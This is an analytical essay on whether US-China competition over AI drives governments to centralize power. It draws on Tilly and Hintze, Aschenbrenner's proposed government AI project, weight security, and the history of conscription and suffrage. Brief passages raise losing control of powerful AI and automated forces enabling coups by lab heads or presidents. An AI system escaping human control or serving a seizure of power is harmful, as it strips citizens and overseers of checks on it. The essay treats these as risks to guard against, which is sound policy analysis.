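# Rivalry between states over AI and the centralization of power at home

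## What the claim is and where it comes from

Competition between states over artificial intelligence (AI) may lead them to centralize power at home, because a foreign rival gives a government reasons to do so that it would otherwise lack. Historians call an older version of this idea the bellicist thesis, which is that war and preparation for war were the main cause of strong central states. European rulers who faced armed neighbours raised armies, built tax offices and administrations to pay for them, and kept much of what they had built when the fighting stopped. The most important rivalry for AI is between the United States and China. It is an interstate rivalry in the usual sense, a lasting competition between states that see each other as threats, whether or not they ever go to war.

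Whether competition between states over AI centralizes power at home is a separate question from whether the rivalry would justify that centralization. Governments may well centralize under pressure from a rival without making anyone safer. A central AI programme might also be the right response to a dangerous rival even if a country's politics never produce one.

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, offered a useful way to keep the two apart. Governments and gangsters both say that they sell protection. For Tilly, someone who supplies a needed shield and has little control over the danger is a legitimate protector, especially if the price is no higher than a competitor's. Someone who produces both the danger and the shield is a racketeer. Tilly thought that many governments operate much like racketeers, since they commonly "simulate,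 stimulate, or even fabricate threats of external war". For AI, this suggests asking how real the threat from the rival's systems is, how much of it the government's own racing has provoked, and whether some less burdensome protection would be enough. A record of what rulers did when they felt threatened bears only on the prediction and cannot answer these questions.

### How war built states

The German historian Otto Hintze argued in a 1906 lecture in Dresden that every state began as an organization for war (Hintze 2006, *Organización Militar y Organización del Estado*, a Spanish translation). He was arguing against writers who treated class conflict as the only force in history. He thought that conflict between nations had mattered far more, and that pressure from outside had shaped the inner structure of states. Tilly later turned this into a causal sequence that starts with a great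 lord who fights neighbours and ends with a bureaucracy.

The sequence begins with rivalry between states. For almost two centuries, Hintze noted, France and the Habsburgs fought for supremacy in Europe, and the constant tension pushed every continental power to arm. A ruler in that position needs soldiers and money every year. Loans helped at first. In 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I of France borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris at 12.5 percent interest. By the death of Louis XIV in 1715, according to the figures that Tilly cites, borrowing for war had brought the royal debt to about 3 billion francs, or about eighteen years of revenue. Lenders expect interest, so in the long run the money had to come from regular taxes.

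Taxes require people to assess, collect and count them, and the modern state emerged as a by-product of this work. Tilly lists tax agencies, police forces, courts, exchequers and account keepers among the things that extraction left behind. Hintze's example is Prussia. The officials who had supplied the army there became the provincial police authorities, every minister of state also held the title of minister of war, and retired sergeants and disabled veterans filled the lower ranks of the civil service.

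Some people resisted paying, and rulers responded by crushing the resistance or making concessions. From the 1620s Cardinal Richelieu, chief minister to Louis XIII, had the castles of rebel lords destroyed and broke the autonomy of the French provinces. The Great Elector of Brandenburg unified scattered territories only after a struggle with the local estates over the upkeep of a standing army. Rulers also let nobles keep their social privileges and gave them posts as officers. Tilly argues that where ordinary people resisted vigorously, the authorities conceded guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal.

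The apparatus stayed after the war ended. Tilly's rule is that the more an activity cost, the greater the "organizational residue" it left, other things being equal. Prussia, a small country trying to match the armies of larger neighbours, ended up with an immense administration for its size. Public finance shows the same pattern, which economists call the ratchet effect. Taxes and spending jump during a war, and afterwards they stay above their pre-war level even if they fall.

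Tilly is explicit that rulers wanted to beat their competitors and did not set out to create national states, or ordinarily foresee them. This makes the prediction more worrying for AI than if it depended on ambitious leaders who wanted a centralized state, because a sincere wish to keep up with a rival would be enough to start the process.

Competition also eliminated states that fell behind. Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, recount Tilly's estimate that Europe had about two hundred political units in 1500 and as few as twenty-five in 1918. Historians still dispute how much of this decline war explains, compared with trade, the Church and dynastic marriage. Tilly himself warned that his 1985 essay offered "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". Scholars tend to reduce the thesis to "more war, more state", which, as a contributor to the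 political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) pointed out, fits Tilly's early work but not his later book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*. In that book, states developed in different ways depending on how much coercion and capital their rulers had available. Cederman and colleagues note that the logic of the thesis is compatible with threats of war as well as war itself, which matters a good deal for AI.

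The sequence produces state capacity, which is a government's ability to tax, administer and enforce its decisions across its territory. Sometimes it also produces limits on the ruler. Britain developed both. Hintze explains that after the revolution of 1688, its standing army was legal only as long as Parliament renewed its approval every year. Even with this limit, the state could tax heavily. On Tilly's figures, British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars, almost three times the French level. Prussia also built a strong state, but its army owed loyalty to the king and not to the constitution, and when the parliament contested control of the army in the 1860s, the crown won.

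Hintze attributed the difference between England and the continent mainly to geography. An island needed a navy more than a large standing army, and a navy is poorly suited to overthrowing a parliament. Tilly put more weight on bargaining. The deals that European rulers struck left them "vulnerable to courts, to assemblies, to withdrawals of credit, services, and expertise". In both accounts, a state's strength is separate from the restraints on its rulers. Those restraints arose because rulers lacked a force they could easily turn on their subjects, or because they depended on subjects who could refuse them money and soldiers.

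### Three senses of centralization

"Centralization" is a slippery word in arguments about AI, since people use it for at least three different shifts of control.

- From many AI developers to one. The clearest example would be a government-led project, meaning a single national effort to build advanced AI under state direction, whoever formally owns it. Such a project might pool the chips and staff of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models.
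- From firms and regions to the national government. On November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing capacity to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, as ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reported from CNN. Federal rules now limit a choice of customers that had belonged to the sellers.
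- From legislature and courts to the executive. A president might, for instance, use emergency powers, which a government may use only while a declared war or crisis lasts, to decide which AI models companies can release, without a vote in Congress or a judge's review.

These shifts can happen together, and in the seventeenth century they often did, as when Richelieu took power from the provinces and gave it to the crown. But they can also go in opposite directions. The November chip rule moved control from firms to the national government, and specifically to the executive, because a department wrote the rule. Michael McCaul, a Republican in the House of Representatives, has since said that he expects bipartisan support in the next Congress for legislation on chip exports. If a statute fixed the terms that the department now sets, the national government would keep its control over the firms,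 but the executive would lose power to the legislature.

Other combinations are possible. A president who waived a safety law by decree would take power from Congress and give it to the labs. Merging all the labs into one project would leave a single developer, but if Congress controlled its budget and courts could hear complaints against it, the executive might have less freedom than it would under secret contracts with five competing companies. So evidence of centralization in one sense is weak evidence of it in another. Tighter control of chip sales does not show that the labs are about to merge, and it shows even less about whether Congress and the courts can still exercise checks and balances, the powers by which legislatures, courts, regional governments and independent bodies stop or correct the executive.

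### Why a rival keeps raising the bar

Staying ahead of a rival and controlling a population require different levels of AI capability. Suppose that a level *c* is enough to watch a country's communications, pick out organizers of dissent and run the police efficiently. A government that cares only about control at home can stop when it reaches *c*. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival must keep its capability above the rival's, *r*, which rises over time. If the rival keeps improving, *r* will eventually exceed *c*, however high *c* is.

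Early modern warfare worked this way. Artillery improved during the fifteenth century and made old castles vulnerable. Engineers responded with a new kind of fortification, the *trace italienne*, which, Tilly writes, rapidly countered the advantage. The balance between attackers and defenders was then roughly what it had been before, but war cost more, which favoured states with a larger tax base. Hintze describes the opposite case in Rome. Once Rome had absorbed the whole civilized world around it, no neighbour could match it, the outside pressure eased, and the empire managed with an army that was small for its population by modern standards.

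Two things follow for AI. First, rulers who already have a firm hold on the country have little domestic reason to keep putting money and authority into AI, but a rival state gives them a reason to. Second, everything a government builds beyond *c* for the race is surplus from its own citizens' point of view. The government would acquire tools for control at home without having set out to get them, and whether it used them would depend on who could stop it.

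The model is crude because it treats the level *c* as fixed, when citizens may get better tools too, including AI of their own. Being ahead may also be worth less than it seems. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that neither country would gain dominance automatically by being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The winner would still have to turn the technology into wealth, military strength and influence, at a cost that compared well with other options, and might sometimes fail. Some effects of AI also matter regardless of who is ahead. Economic growth is worth having whatever the rival does, and losing control of a powerful system, which CNAS lists among the ways AGI could alter the balance of power, might harm both sides.

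The kind of centralization to expect also depends on how a state tries to stay ahead. It can raise its own capability or hold down *r*. Raising its own capability invites arguments for pooling the labs. Holding down *r* requires power over exporters and data centres, which a government can exercise without merging or nationalizing the country's labs. The US government has lately put much of its effort into holding down *r*.

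### The contest in late 2026

The United States and China compete over the chips that train and run AI, the most capable models, and what those models might bring: faster growth, new weapons and influence over the information that the rest of the world sees. The conflict is most open over chips. The November rule closed a gap that had let Chinese companies legally draw as much as a quarter of their computing power from Nvidia chips in other countries, chiefly Malaysia, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Some of those chips may now go to American firms. Early in December, senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in a hearing that Digital Journal's *The US-China chip war in dates* (2026) calls "bruising". Tao's *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*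 (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites a CNBC report that the chip limits, together with efforts to stop Chinese developers from training models on the outputs of American ones, could widen the gap between the two countries' leading models through 2027. It also cites Chinese analysts who expect demand for cheap AI services to speed the move to Chinese-made chips. Access to models is also an issue. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep...* (2026) reported that in July Jacob Helberg, the architect of Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on technology supply chains, described brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models as a measure to keep infrastructure safe.

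CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley, and may never do so. American policy is also unsettled. In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds see Washington choosing between bargaining with China over technology and seriously enforcing its controls on chips and computing power. They think a muddled middle path is most likely. They consider recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI, central to the dispute. This matters to the argument about power at home because a small lead in such a technology might grow quickly, and a government that believes this has a reason to hurry.

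People who accept that the rivalry is real disagree about what it means for power at home. Some hold that it requires central control, because only a government can guard the most dangerous AI from foreign spies and gather enough resources to stay ahead. Others fear that the rivalry would give governments both a motive and an excuse to build AI that can replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers, freeing rulers from the people who used to restrain them. A third group thinks that dispersed power competes better, because rival labs, open criticism and independent courts catch mistakes that a single central authority would carry through.

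## The case that rivalry requires a government-led AI project

The best-known version of the argument for central control is *The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would have some kind of AGI project under way by 2027 or 2028. He expected AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person at nearly all intellectual work, and he thought no government would let a startup build that alone. A congressional commission and several policy groups have since made similar proposals, mostly for the same reasons.

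### The prediction

Aschenbrenner expected the US government to neglect the danger for years and then act very fast, as it did with Covid in early 2020. He recalls that the mayor of New York was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows well into the outbreak. Within weeks, the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than a tenth of national output.

His other comparison is with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about it in 1939, but the committee that followed did little. Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 of research money, about $135,000 today. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable. The American committee ignored the British report for months, and the full-scale effort began only in December. Aschenbrenner expected the government to be similarly slow to act on AI, until a frightening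 demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies in the labs turned scattered alarm into a consensus around 2026 or 2027.

The two cases show that a government can change course quickly. They are weaker evidence that it will take over a technology, since private drug companies still developed the vaccines in 2020, under government contracts. In both cases the alarm proved right and the government eventually acted, so they provide little evidence of how often such alarms are wrong or lead to no action.

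Aschenbrenner suggests that the project could be a joint venture between the labs, the big cloud companies and the government, without outright nationalization. He compares it to the Defense Department's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), Congress would pay for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. This would centralize AI in all three senses: one developer would replace several, the national government would direct it, and a chain of command would put the executive in charge of its most important decisions. Civilian uses would return to private companies once the danger had passed, much as Boeing drew on its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

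He insists that his main claim is descriptive, not normative. But he also calls the project "the only sane one" of the available options and argues that if it is coming anyway, it had better come early. His prediction is therefore also part of his argument for the project. Anyone who doubts that a project is inevitable, as many advocates of dispersed power do, has to judge the case for it on its merits.

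### What a short lead is worth

In another chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of a few years in superintelligence could decide a war. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of twenty to thirty years destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At ten times the ordinary pace, a lead of two or three years would be equivalent to the coalition's lead of twenty or thirty.

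The same arithmetic does not support his stronger claim, that a lead of months could be enough. At ten times the ordinary pace, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of ordinary progress, which is useful but much smaller than the gap in the Gulf War. It would equal twenty years only if progress ran at eighty times the ordinary pace. Aschenbrenner instead argues that if AI takes over AI research and speeds it up, a few months might separate systems about as capable as people from systems far more capable. The first of these more capable systems might cripple an opponent's forces by hacking, before anyone had built a new weapon.

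Both versions assume that a lead in AI research quickly becomes a military lead. The coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991 came from weapons it had already built and trained crews to use. As CNAS argues, whoever builds AGI first would still have to turn it into military strength. China also has nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence could find the quietest submarines and send swarms of tiny drones to sabotage a nuclear arsenal before its owner could use it. This is the most speculative step in the argument, and he grants that unknown scientific limits and many frictions could slow things down.

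Officials do not have to be confident in any of this to act on it, because even a small chance that a rival could disarm the country would justify expensive precautions. But Chinese officials can reason the same way. Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort if and when the Communist Party "wakes up" to AGI, which on CNAS's evidence has not fully happened. An openly declared American crash programme might change that. By Tilly's test, the government would then be creating part of the danger it offered protection from.

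A lead might also give a country time to make its AI safe, and I think this is a better argument for merging the labs than the military one. Aschenbrenner imagines a country pausing for six months, in the middle of the fastest progress, to make sure it can control its systems. It could do this with a two-year lead but not with a two-month one. Competing labs have trouble pausing even when their country is well ahead, because each fears the others, but a single project could pause if its leaders wanted to. Aschenbrenner pictures those leaders considering a three-month delay because safety measurements are ambiguous, just as intelligence reports arrive that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He is not confident that a government would handle this well, but he does think startups would handle it worse.

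### Keeping model weights from a hostile state

Aschenbrenner thinks that security alone makes a government project necessary. A lead in AI is worth little if a rival can steal the model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He argues that a private company probably could not keep its weights safe if Chinese intelligence made stealing them its top priority. Researchers would need extreme vetting and constant monitoring, and they would have to work in secure rooms and accept limits on their freedom to leave. The data centres would also need guards. He doubts that anyone but the state can do all this.

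The most detailed evidence that the labs are poorly secured comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025). Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than a hundred specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces operators and constitutional lawyers, and concluded that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. In an earlier investigation, insiders had told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher passed on a joke that their employer was "the leading Chinese AI lab". Harris and Harris add that Beijing may at times know more than Washington about a lab's newest work, because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and American agencies do not. They argue that the United States has no lead over China until it secures the labs.

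Much of this rests on anonymous sources. The public cases that Harris and Harris cite, such as the former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms, show that the spying is real but not that anyone has copied a frontier model's weights. Still, the worry seems sound to me, because a company that loses its weights bears only part of the damage and so has too little reason to pay for protection. Those who favour light regulation reply that companies already want to avoid Chinese domination, as War on the Rocks (2025) reports. Companies surely do, but each would also like its competitors to bear the cost of preventing it.

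The remedy may or may not have to be a government project, depending on why security is poor. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that the company's leaders understood the danger and did not care, because they expected a minor penalty at most, whereas slowing down to improve security could make them lose the race. If that is right, binding standards with serious penalties might fix the problem by changing companies' incentives. But the state would have to do much of the security work itself if even a willing company could not keep out a determined intelligence service.

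Government control doesn't guarantee secrecy either. Soviet spies stole bomb designs from Los Alamos. While discussing Chinese cyber theft more broadly, Andrew Lohn mentioned the theft of personnel records from the US government's Office of Personnel Management in testimony to a congressional commission on China (Lohn 2026). Harris and Harris warn that a national project built with today's components could end up with Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its data centres, because American suppliers rely on Chinese factories for key parts. Replacing those suppliers would take years, whoever owned the labs.

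A country can also lose its lead without anyone stealing its models' weights, because a rival developer can learn from the models' answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in a joint report in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese ones. Guards and secure rooms can't prevent such extraction while a model is on sale. A government project could prevent it by withholding its best models from the public, but the public would then lose most of their benefits.

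Some proposals address the security problem without a merger. The Institute for Progress (IFP 2025) asked the government to speed up and secure the construction of data centres and to build a quick way of testing models for national security risks. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of the frontier labs as its own responsibility rather than a private business decision. Securing the labs this way would leave several developers in place, and in that sense it would centralize much less than Aschenbrenner's project. It would still move decisions from the companies to the national government, and to the executive in particular.

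One argument for starting now is that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months, as War on the Rocks notes. A government that waited for proof of a decisive theft would need years before it could prevent the next one. This supports building secure sites early, but the government can do that before anyone decides who should run the labs.

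### From an essay to official recommendations

Five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it on relations with China, officially recommended a government project. In the first item of its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), the commission asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The executive branch would receive broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies. The secretary of defense would give items the project needed a "DX Rating", the highest priority for defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

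These details matter more for checks and balances than the comparison with the bomb does. Multi-year contracts would weaken the kind of control that Parliament kept over the English army by requiring yearly approval. A priority rating would also let the executive decide who gets scarce chips and equipment first, without owning any labs.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the programme, told Axios (2025) that the government would work through contracts with AI companies, as he said it had for the atomic bomb and the moon landing. When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he answered that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, and that the country would have to confront the risks along the way. This leaves open whether either government could control it. Kuiken also said that Americans should assume China might surprise them at any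 time, and should not rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. That is prudent up to a point, but if a lack of evidence of Chinese progress can never be reassuring, the government has no way to learn that the emergency is over.

The Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, a memo to the president from an American think tank, proposes several "moonshots" in parallel. It argues that the country can make more than one attempt because AGI does not depend on hardware alone. One moonshot would be a computing cluster on a military base near Washington, headed by a general and overseen by the president's AI adviser. A steering committee like the one that launched American work on radar and the atomic bomb in 1940 would report directly to the president. The National Security Council would prepare options to destroy, disrupt or delay foreign AGI systems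 that a rival had turned into weapons. The memo leaves the question of nationalization for later. Its plan would centralize a great deal of power in the executive but keep several developers, unlike the merger that Aschenbrenner expected.

A commentary in the South China Morning Post disputes the comparison with the 1940s. Private contractors such as DuPont worked on the Manhattan Project, but the state had final authority over it. The commentary argues that the government has sunk from owner to tenant in the Genesis Mission, a US plan to combine the resources of the Energy Department with those of technology companies. If so, a project built on contracts might give the government less control over AI than the project's supporters hope, because the government would depend on companies that own the computers and employ the experts.

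The Commission's later proposals lean more towards holding China back than towards building AGI. USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) first recommends a single agency for economic pressure, which would include the offices that now run export controls and sanctions. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the November 2026 recommendations, describes proposals to review the security of Chinese models in sensitive American uses and to require exporters of advanced chips to China to prove that their sales do not take capacity from American users. The summary mentions no AGI project, although Kuiken and Randall Schriver, who had joined him in the Axios interview, now lead the Commission.

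### Who should command a decisive weapon

Even if the labs could keep their secrets, Aschenbrenner would want the government in charge, because he thinks superintelligence will be the most powerful weapon in the world and that no chief executive should command it. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final authority over the nuclear arsenal. He argues that the head of a lab might even be able to overthrow the government, and would not need the staff's help because AI would have replaced most of them by then.

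In an exchange recounted in Control Plane, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected to Aschenbrenner that Microsoft's chief executive could already order engineers to find unknown flaws in Windows and break into the president's computer. Aschenbrenner replied that the government would shut the company down. This reply supports Patel's side as much as Aschenbrenner's, because it means that a state can restrain a company with dangerous abilities without owning it. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June 2026. The case for taking command in advance therefore also has to assume that a lab could become too strong to stop before officials noticed.

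Noah Smith, an economics writer, similarly argues that states will try to take control of frontier AI in some way once it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. He wrote in Asia Times during a dispute between the AI company Anthropic, which wanted limits on how the military used its models, and the Department of War, which had designated the company a "supply chain risk". Smith argues that a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone, which is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working cannon. Many people in the industry expect AI to become at least as powerful as a nuclear weapon. If they are right, he says, its private owners would be warlords and the elected government would be subordinate to them, which no state, democratic or not, could be expected to accept.

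Smith cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who points out that voters elected the president, not Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Smith also quotes Dean Ball, who takes the other side. Ball concedes that a private company should probably not set policy for the military, but he thinks the government should have responded by canceling the contract. In his view, by threatening Anthropic's existence instead, the government told every firm in the country to do business on its terms or be ruined, and this ends private property as a limit on power.

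I find Smith's principle hard to reject, but it requires less than a government-led project. Private companies build tanks, and the state keeps its monopoly of force because the companies may not use the tanks or sell them freely. Aschenbrenner notes that contractors make components of nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. A state could likewise license frontier labs, forbid some uses and keep the power to switch systems off. However, the same model could write software for a bank and plan a cyberattack, so there is no obvious point at which it becomes a finished weapon. This is a reason for close supervision, and perhaps for withholding some models, but it does not settle whether there should be one developer or several.

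Smith's argument also does not depend on China. A private army would threaten the American state even if the United States had no foreign rivals. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) does not depend on China either, since it objects to leaving a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. Rivalry adds urgency, and it gives officials an argument that may persuade people who would otherwise oppose public control of industry. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), complains that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety or security. The warning is fair, but governments kept nuclear weapons to themselves and few people regret it.

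### Whether constitutional checks carry over

Aschenbrenner's last argument is that public institutions have passed tests that company governance has not. He calls it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century defender of inherited institutions. The US military could already kill almost every civilian in the country or seize power, he writes, but laws, courts, checks and norms with a record of hundreds of years prevent this, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. He adds that nobody proposes to restrain the government by giving private companies their own nuclear arsenals. By contrast, he argues, the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed at the first test. He probably means OpenAI, whose nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023 and took him back within days.

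This favours a government project only if the old checks work on the new technology, and some of those checks depend on people. A general, for example, can block an illegal order by refusing to carry it out. But if automation would let the head of a lab stage a coup without employees, it would also let the head of a government project stage one without officers and officials. Aschenbrenner makes this point about dictators, arguing that robotic soldiers and police programmed to obey one leader would end the risk of coups and popular revolts. He gives no reason why they would be less obedient to an elected president.

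Other checks need time to work. Aschenbrenner expects a period in which the situation changes every week and leaders make life-or-death decisions on unclear evidence. Judges usually rule on what has already happened, and Congress normally sets the budgets of federal agencies once a year. By the time they reviewed a decision to train or use a system, several more powerful ones might already have replaced it. Data centres and power plants take years to build, so Congress has time to refuse to pay for them or to attach conditions. Its control is weakest after construction, when the executive has the computers and needs no further vote to decide what to run on them.

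Secrecy makes both problems worse. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that neither Congress as a whole nor the vice president knew about the Manhattan Project. He suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials this time. That would give senators a say over who runs the project, but little knowledge of what those people do inside a closed facility.

Harris and Harris admit that traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". They want safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use superintelligence unchecked. But the American president has sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, as Gibbons (2026) points out in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*. Copying that arrangement would therefore produce the concentration of power that Harris and Harris hope to prevent. Members of Congress have proposed bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear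 weapons first, and some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree to a launch.

The nuclear record is also weak evidence that presidents would resist using AI against political opponents. They have not turned nuclear weapons on their own citizens, but those weapons are almost useless for governing. A president cannot use a warhead to read citizens' messages, audit opponents or replace uncooperative civil servants. A superintelligent system could help with all of this every day, at little cost and without any single act as shocking as a launch.

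Aschenbrenner can fairly reply that the alternative is worse, since even a weakened constitution may still restrain people better than a company board does. But private labs also operate under the constitution. Congress can regulate them, courts can hear cases against them, and they can sue the government or refuse a contract, as Anthropic's dispute showed. Moving the most capable AI into a single project under the executive would keep Congress and the courts but remove the independent companies they now act on. The constitutional argument supports public authority over AI, including the power to stop a lab, much more than it supports having the executive run the only lab.

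## The case that rivalry would free rulers from the citizens they used to need

Rulers depend on many people besides the generals who can refuse an illegal order. Rulers who faced armed rivals needed ordinary people to fight, pay taxes and work in factories, and people whose help a ruler needs can ask for something in return. Many historians and economists think this is partly how citizens of Western countries got the vote and the welfare state. If AI and autonomous weapons can do the fighting and much of the work, a foreign rival would still push a government to become stronger, but the government would have less reason to please its citizens.

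There is reasonable historical evidence that citizens sometimes gained rights because rulers depended on them. It is much harder to test whether citizens would lose those rights once rulers stopped depending on them, because no state has yet replaced most of its soldiers and workers with machines.

### When armies needed millions of people

For most of the last four centuries, rulers fought their wars with a small part of the population. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected army sizes for thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They analysed 443 cases, each a year in which one of these powers was at war. In the seventeenth, eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the average wartime army made up less than 2 percent of its country's population. In the twentieth century it made up 3.4 percent and had almost 2.8 million soldiers, up from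 about 480,000 in the nineteenth.

Onorato and colleagues credit the railway with making mass armies possible. Earlier armies had to feed themselves largely from the land they marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, wartime armies were larger by about 2.1 percent of the population, allowing for lasting differences between countries. After 1970, around when cruise missiles became practical, they were smaller by about 2 percent of the population. There was no clear change after 1789, although many scholars believe that the French Revolution created the mass army by giving people a nation to fight for.

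Countries with more railway track also fielded more soldiers. This is probably not because governments built railways to support bigger armies, since those that expected a war usually took control of existing lines rather than building more. The result for cruise missiles is less certain because great powers have fought few wars since 1970 and acquired many other long-range weapons in the same decades. Still, the result suggests that the need for soldiers had already fallen once, well before anyone could automate a soldier's judgement.

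Mass armies also changed who served. Until the late nineteenth century, wealthy men in most of Europe could avoid service or pay a substitute. Austria ended these privileges in 1868 and Russia in 1874, so governments began to need the sons of the middle classes as well as peasants and the urban poor.

### Why rulers might pay with votes

An elite that needs soldiers may have to give them the vote, because a promise of money may not be enough. Ticchi and Vindigni (2008) explain why in *War and Endogenous Democracy*. Soldiers would collect much of the reward after the war, when the elite needs them less and would rather keep the money. Conscripts who expect the elite to break its promise will not fight hard, and their officers cannot watch all of them. The vote makes the promise believable, because citizens who control the government can set taxes and benefits themselves.

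In Ticchi and Vindigni's model, a more dangerous rival does not always bring citizens more rights, even when the army needs everyone. A rich minority rules a majority that does the fighting. If too few citizens make an effort in a war, the country loses, and everyone gives up a fixed share of their income to the enemy for ever. If the elite breaks a promise, citizens make no effort in the next war. An elite that would lose little in a defeat concedes nothing and accepts the risk. An elite that would lose a great deal can credibly promise benefits, because breaking its word would make defeat in the next war too likely, so citizens get welfare without the vote. Ticchi and Vindigni think that Prussia, and later Germany, took this path. The elite grants the vote only when its potential loss is between these extremes and fighting is enough of a burden that smaller promises won't persuade citizens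 to make an effort.

The model applies only to mass armies. In early modern Europe, wars between professional armies helped to destroy parliaments on the continent, which Ticchi and Vindigni consider compatible with their theory. These wars are probably the closest precedent for the fear about AI. Rulers like the Great Elector of Brandenburg were under intense military pressure but did not need most of their subjects to fight willingly, and they gathered power instead of sharing it. They still needed their subjects' taxes, though, and machines might one day provide that revenue as well.

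Many countries adopted universal suffrage around the world wars. Ticchi and Vindigni list Austria and Sweden in 1918, Germany and the Netherlands in 1919, and France and Italy in 1946. Britain mobilized 13 percent of its population in the First World War, and Germany and France about 20 percent each. But Sweden and the Netherlands stayed neutral in that war, so their reforms can't have been a simple reward for fighting.

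*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) more carefully tests two ways in which conscription might bring democracy. First, citizens might demand the vote in return for service. Men should then gain it mainly during wars, when service is most dangerous. Second, rulers might grant reforms because they fear a large body of men with military training. Those reforms should then come mainly after wars, when the soldiers return, and should go beyond the vote. The data cover 1,371 cases since 1817, each a year in which a country still denied some men the vote. Governments extended the vote to poorer men in 47 of these cases. Conscription made an extension more likely, but only in wartime, which fits the first explanation.

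Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and other democratic reforms, and conscript armies did not protect democracies from coups. On this evidence, military service helped citizens win the vote but not the rest of constitutional government. Even the link with the vote is somewhat fragile, because it rests on only 47 extensions of the vote, and only some of those happened during wars. The timing is also imprecise, because the analysis compares each year's reforms with the previous year's conditions, so a reform in 1919 could count as a wartime one.

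### When the vote came without war

Britain widened its electorate in 1832, in peacetime, after two years of rural riots. Most American states dropped property qualifications for white men early in the nineteenth century, long before the country had a mass army. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have proposed a different explanation for such reforms, that elites share power to prevent a revolution. *Workers of the World, Unite!*, a study of European countries between 1820 and 1938, supports this. It uses revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to measure the threat a government would have felt, and finds that governments extended the vote when this threat was higher.

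This weakens the claim that rivalry between states led to democracy, but AI could still leave citizens with less power. If people won the vote because rulers feared revolt, then automated surveillance and robotic police would weaken their position by making revolts easier to crush, whether or not the government had a foreign rival. Rivalry would matter mainly because it gave the government a reason to build those tools.

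Human soldiers in America were also often poor protectors of citizens' rights. Lieberman (2025), in *The State, War-Making & Democratization in the United States*, examined 86 occasions between the Civil War era and the 1960s when the federal government sent troops to deal with trouble at home. Thirty-six were labour disputes, and the army took the employers' side in almost every one. Another 14 were responses to draft resistance, which shows that the government obtained some military service by force, without offering anything in return. In 1932, when veterans of the First World War camped in Washington to ask for early payment of their promised service pensions, President Hoover sent the army to drive them out, and soldiers burned their shanties.

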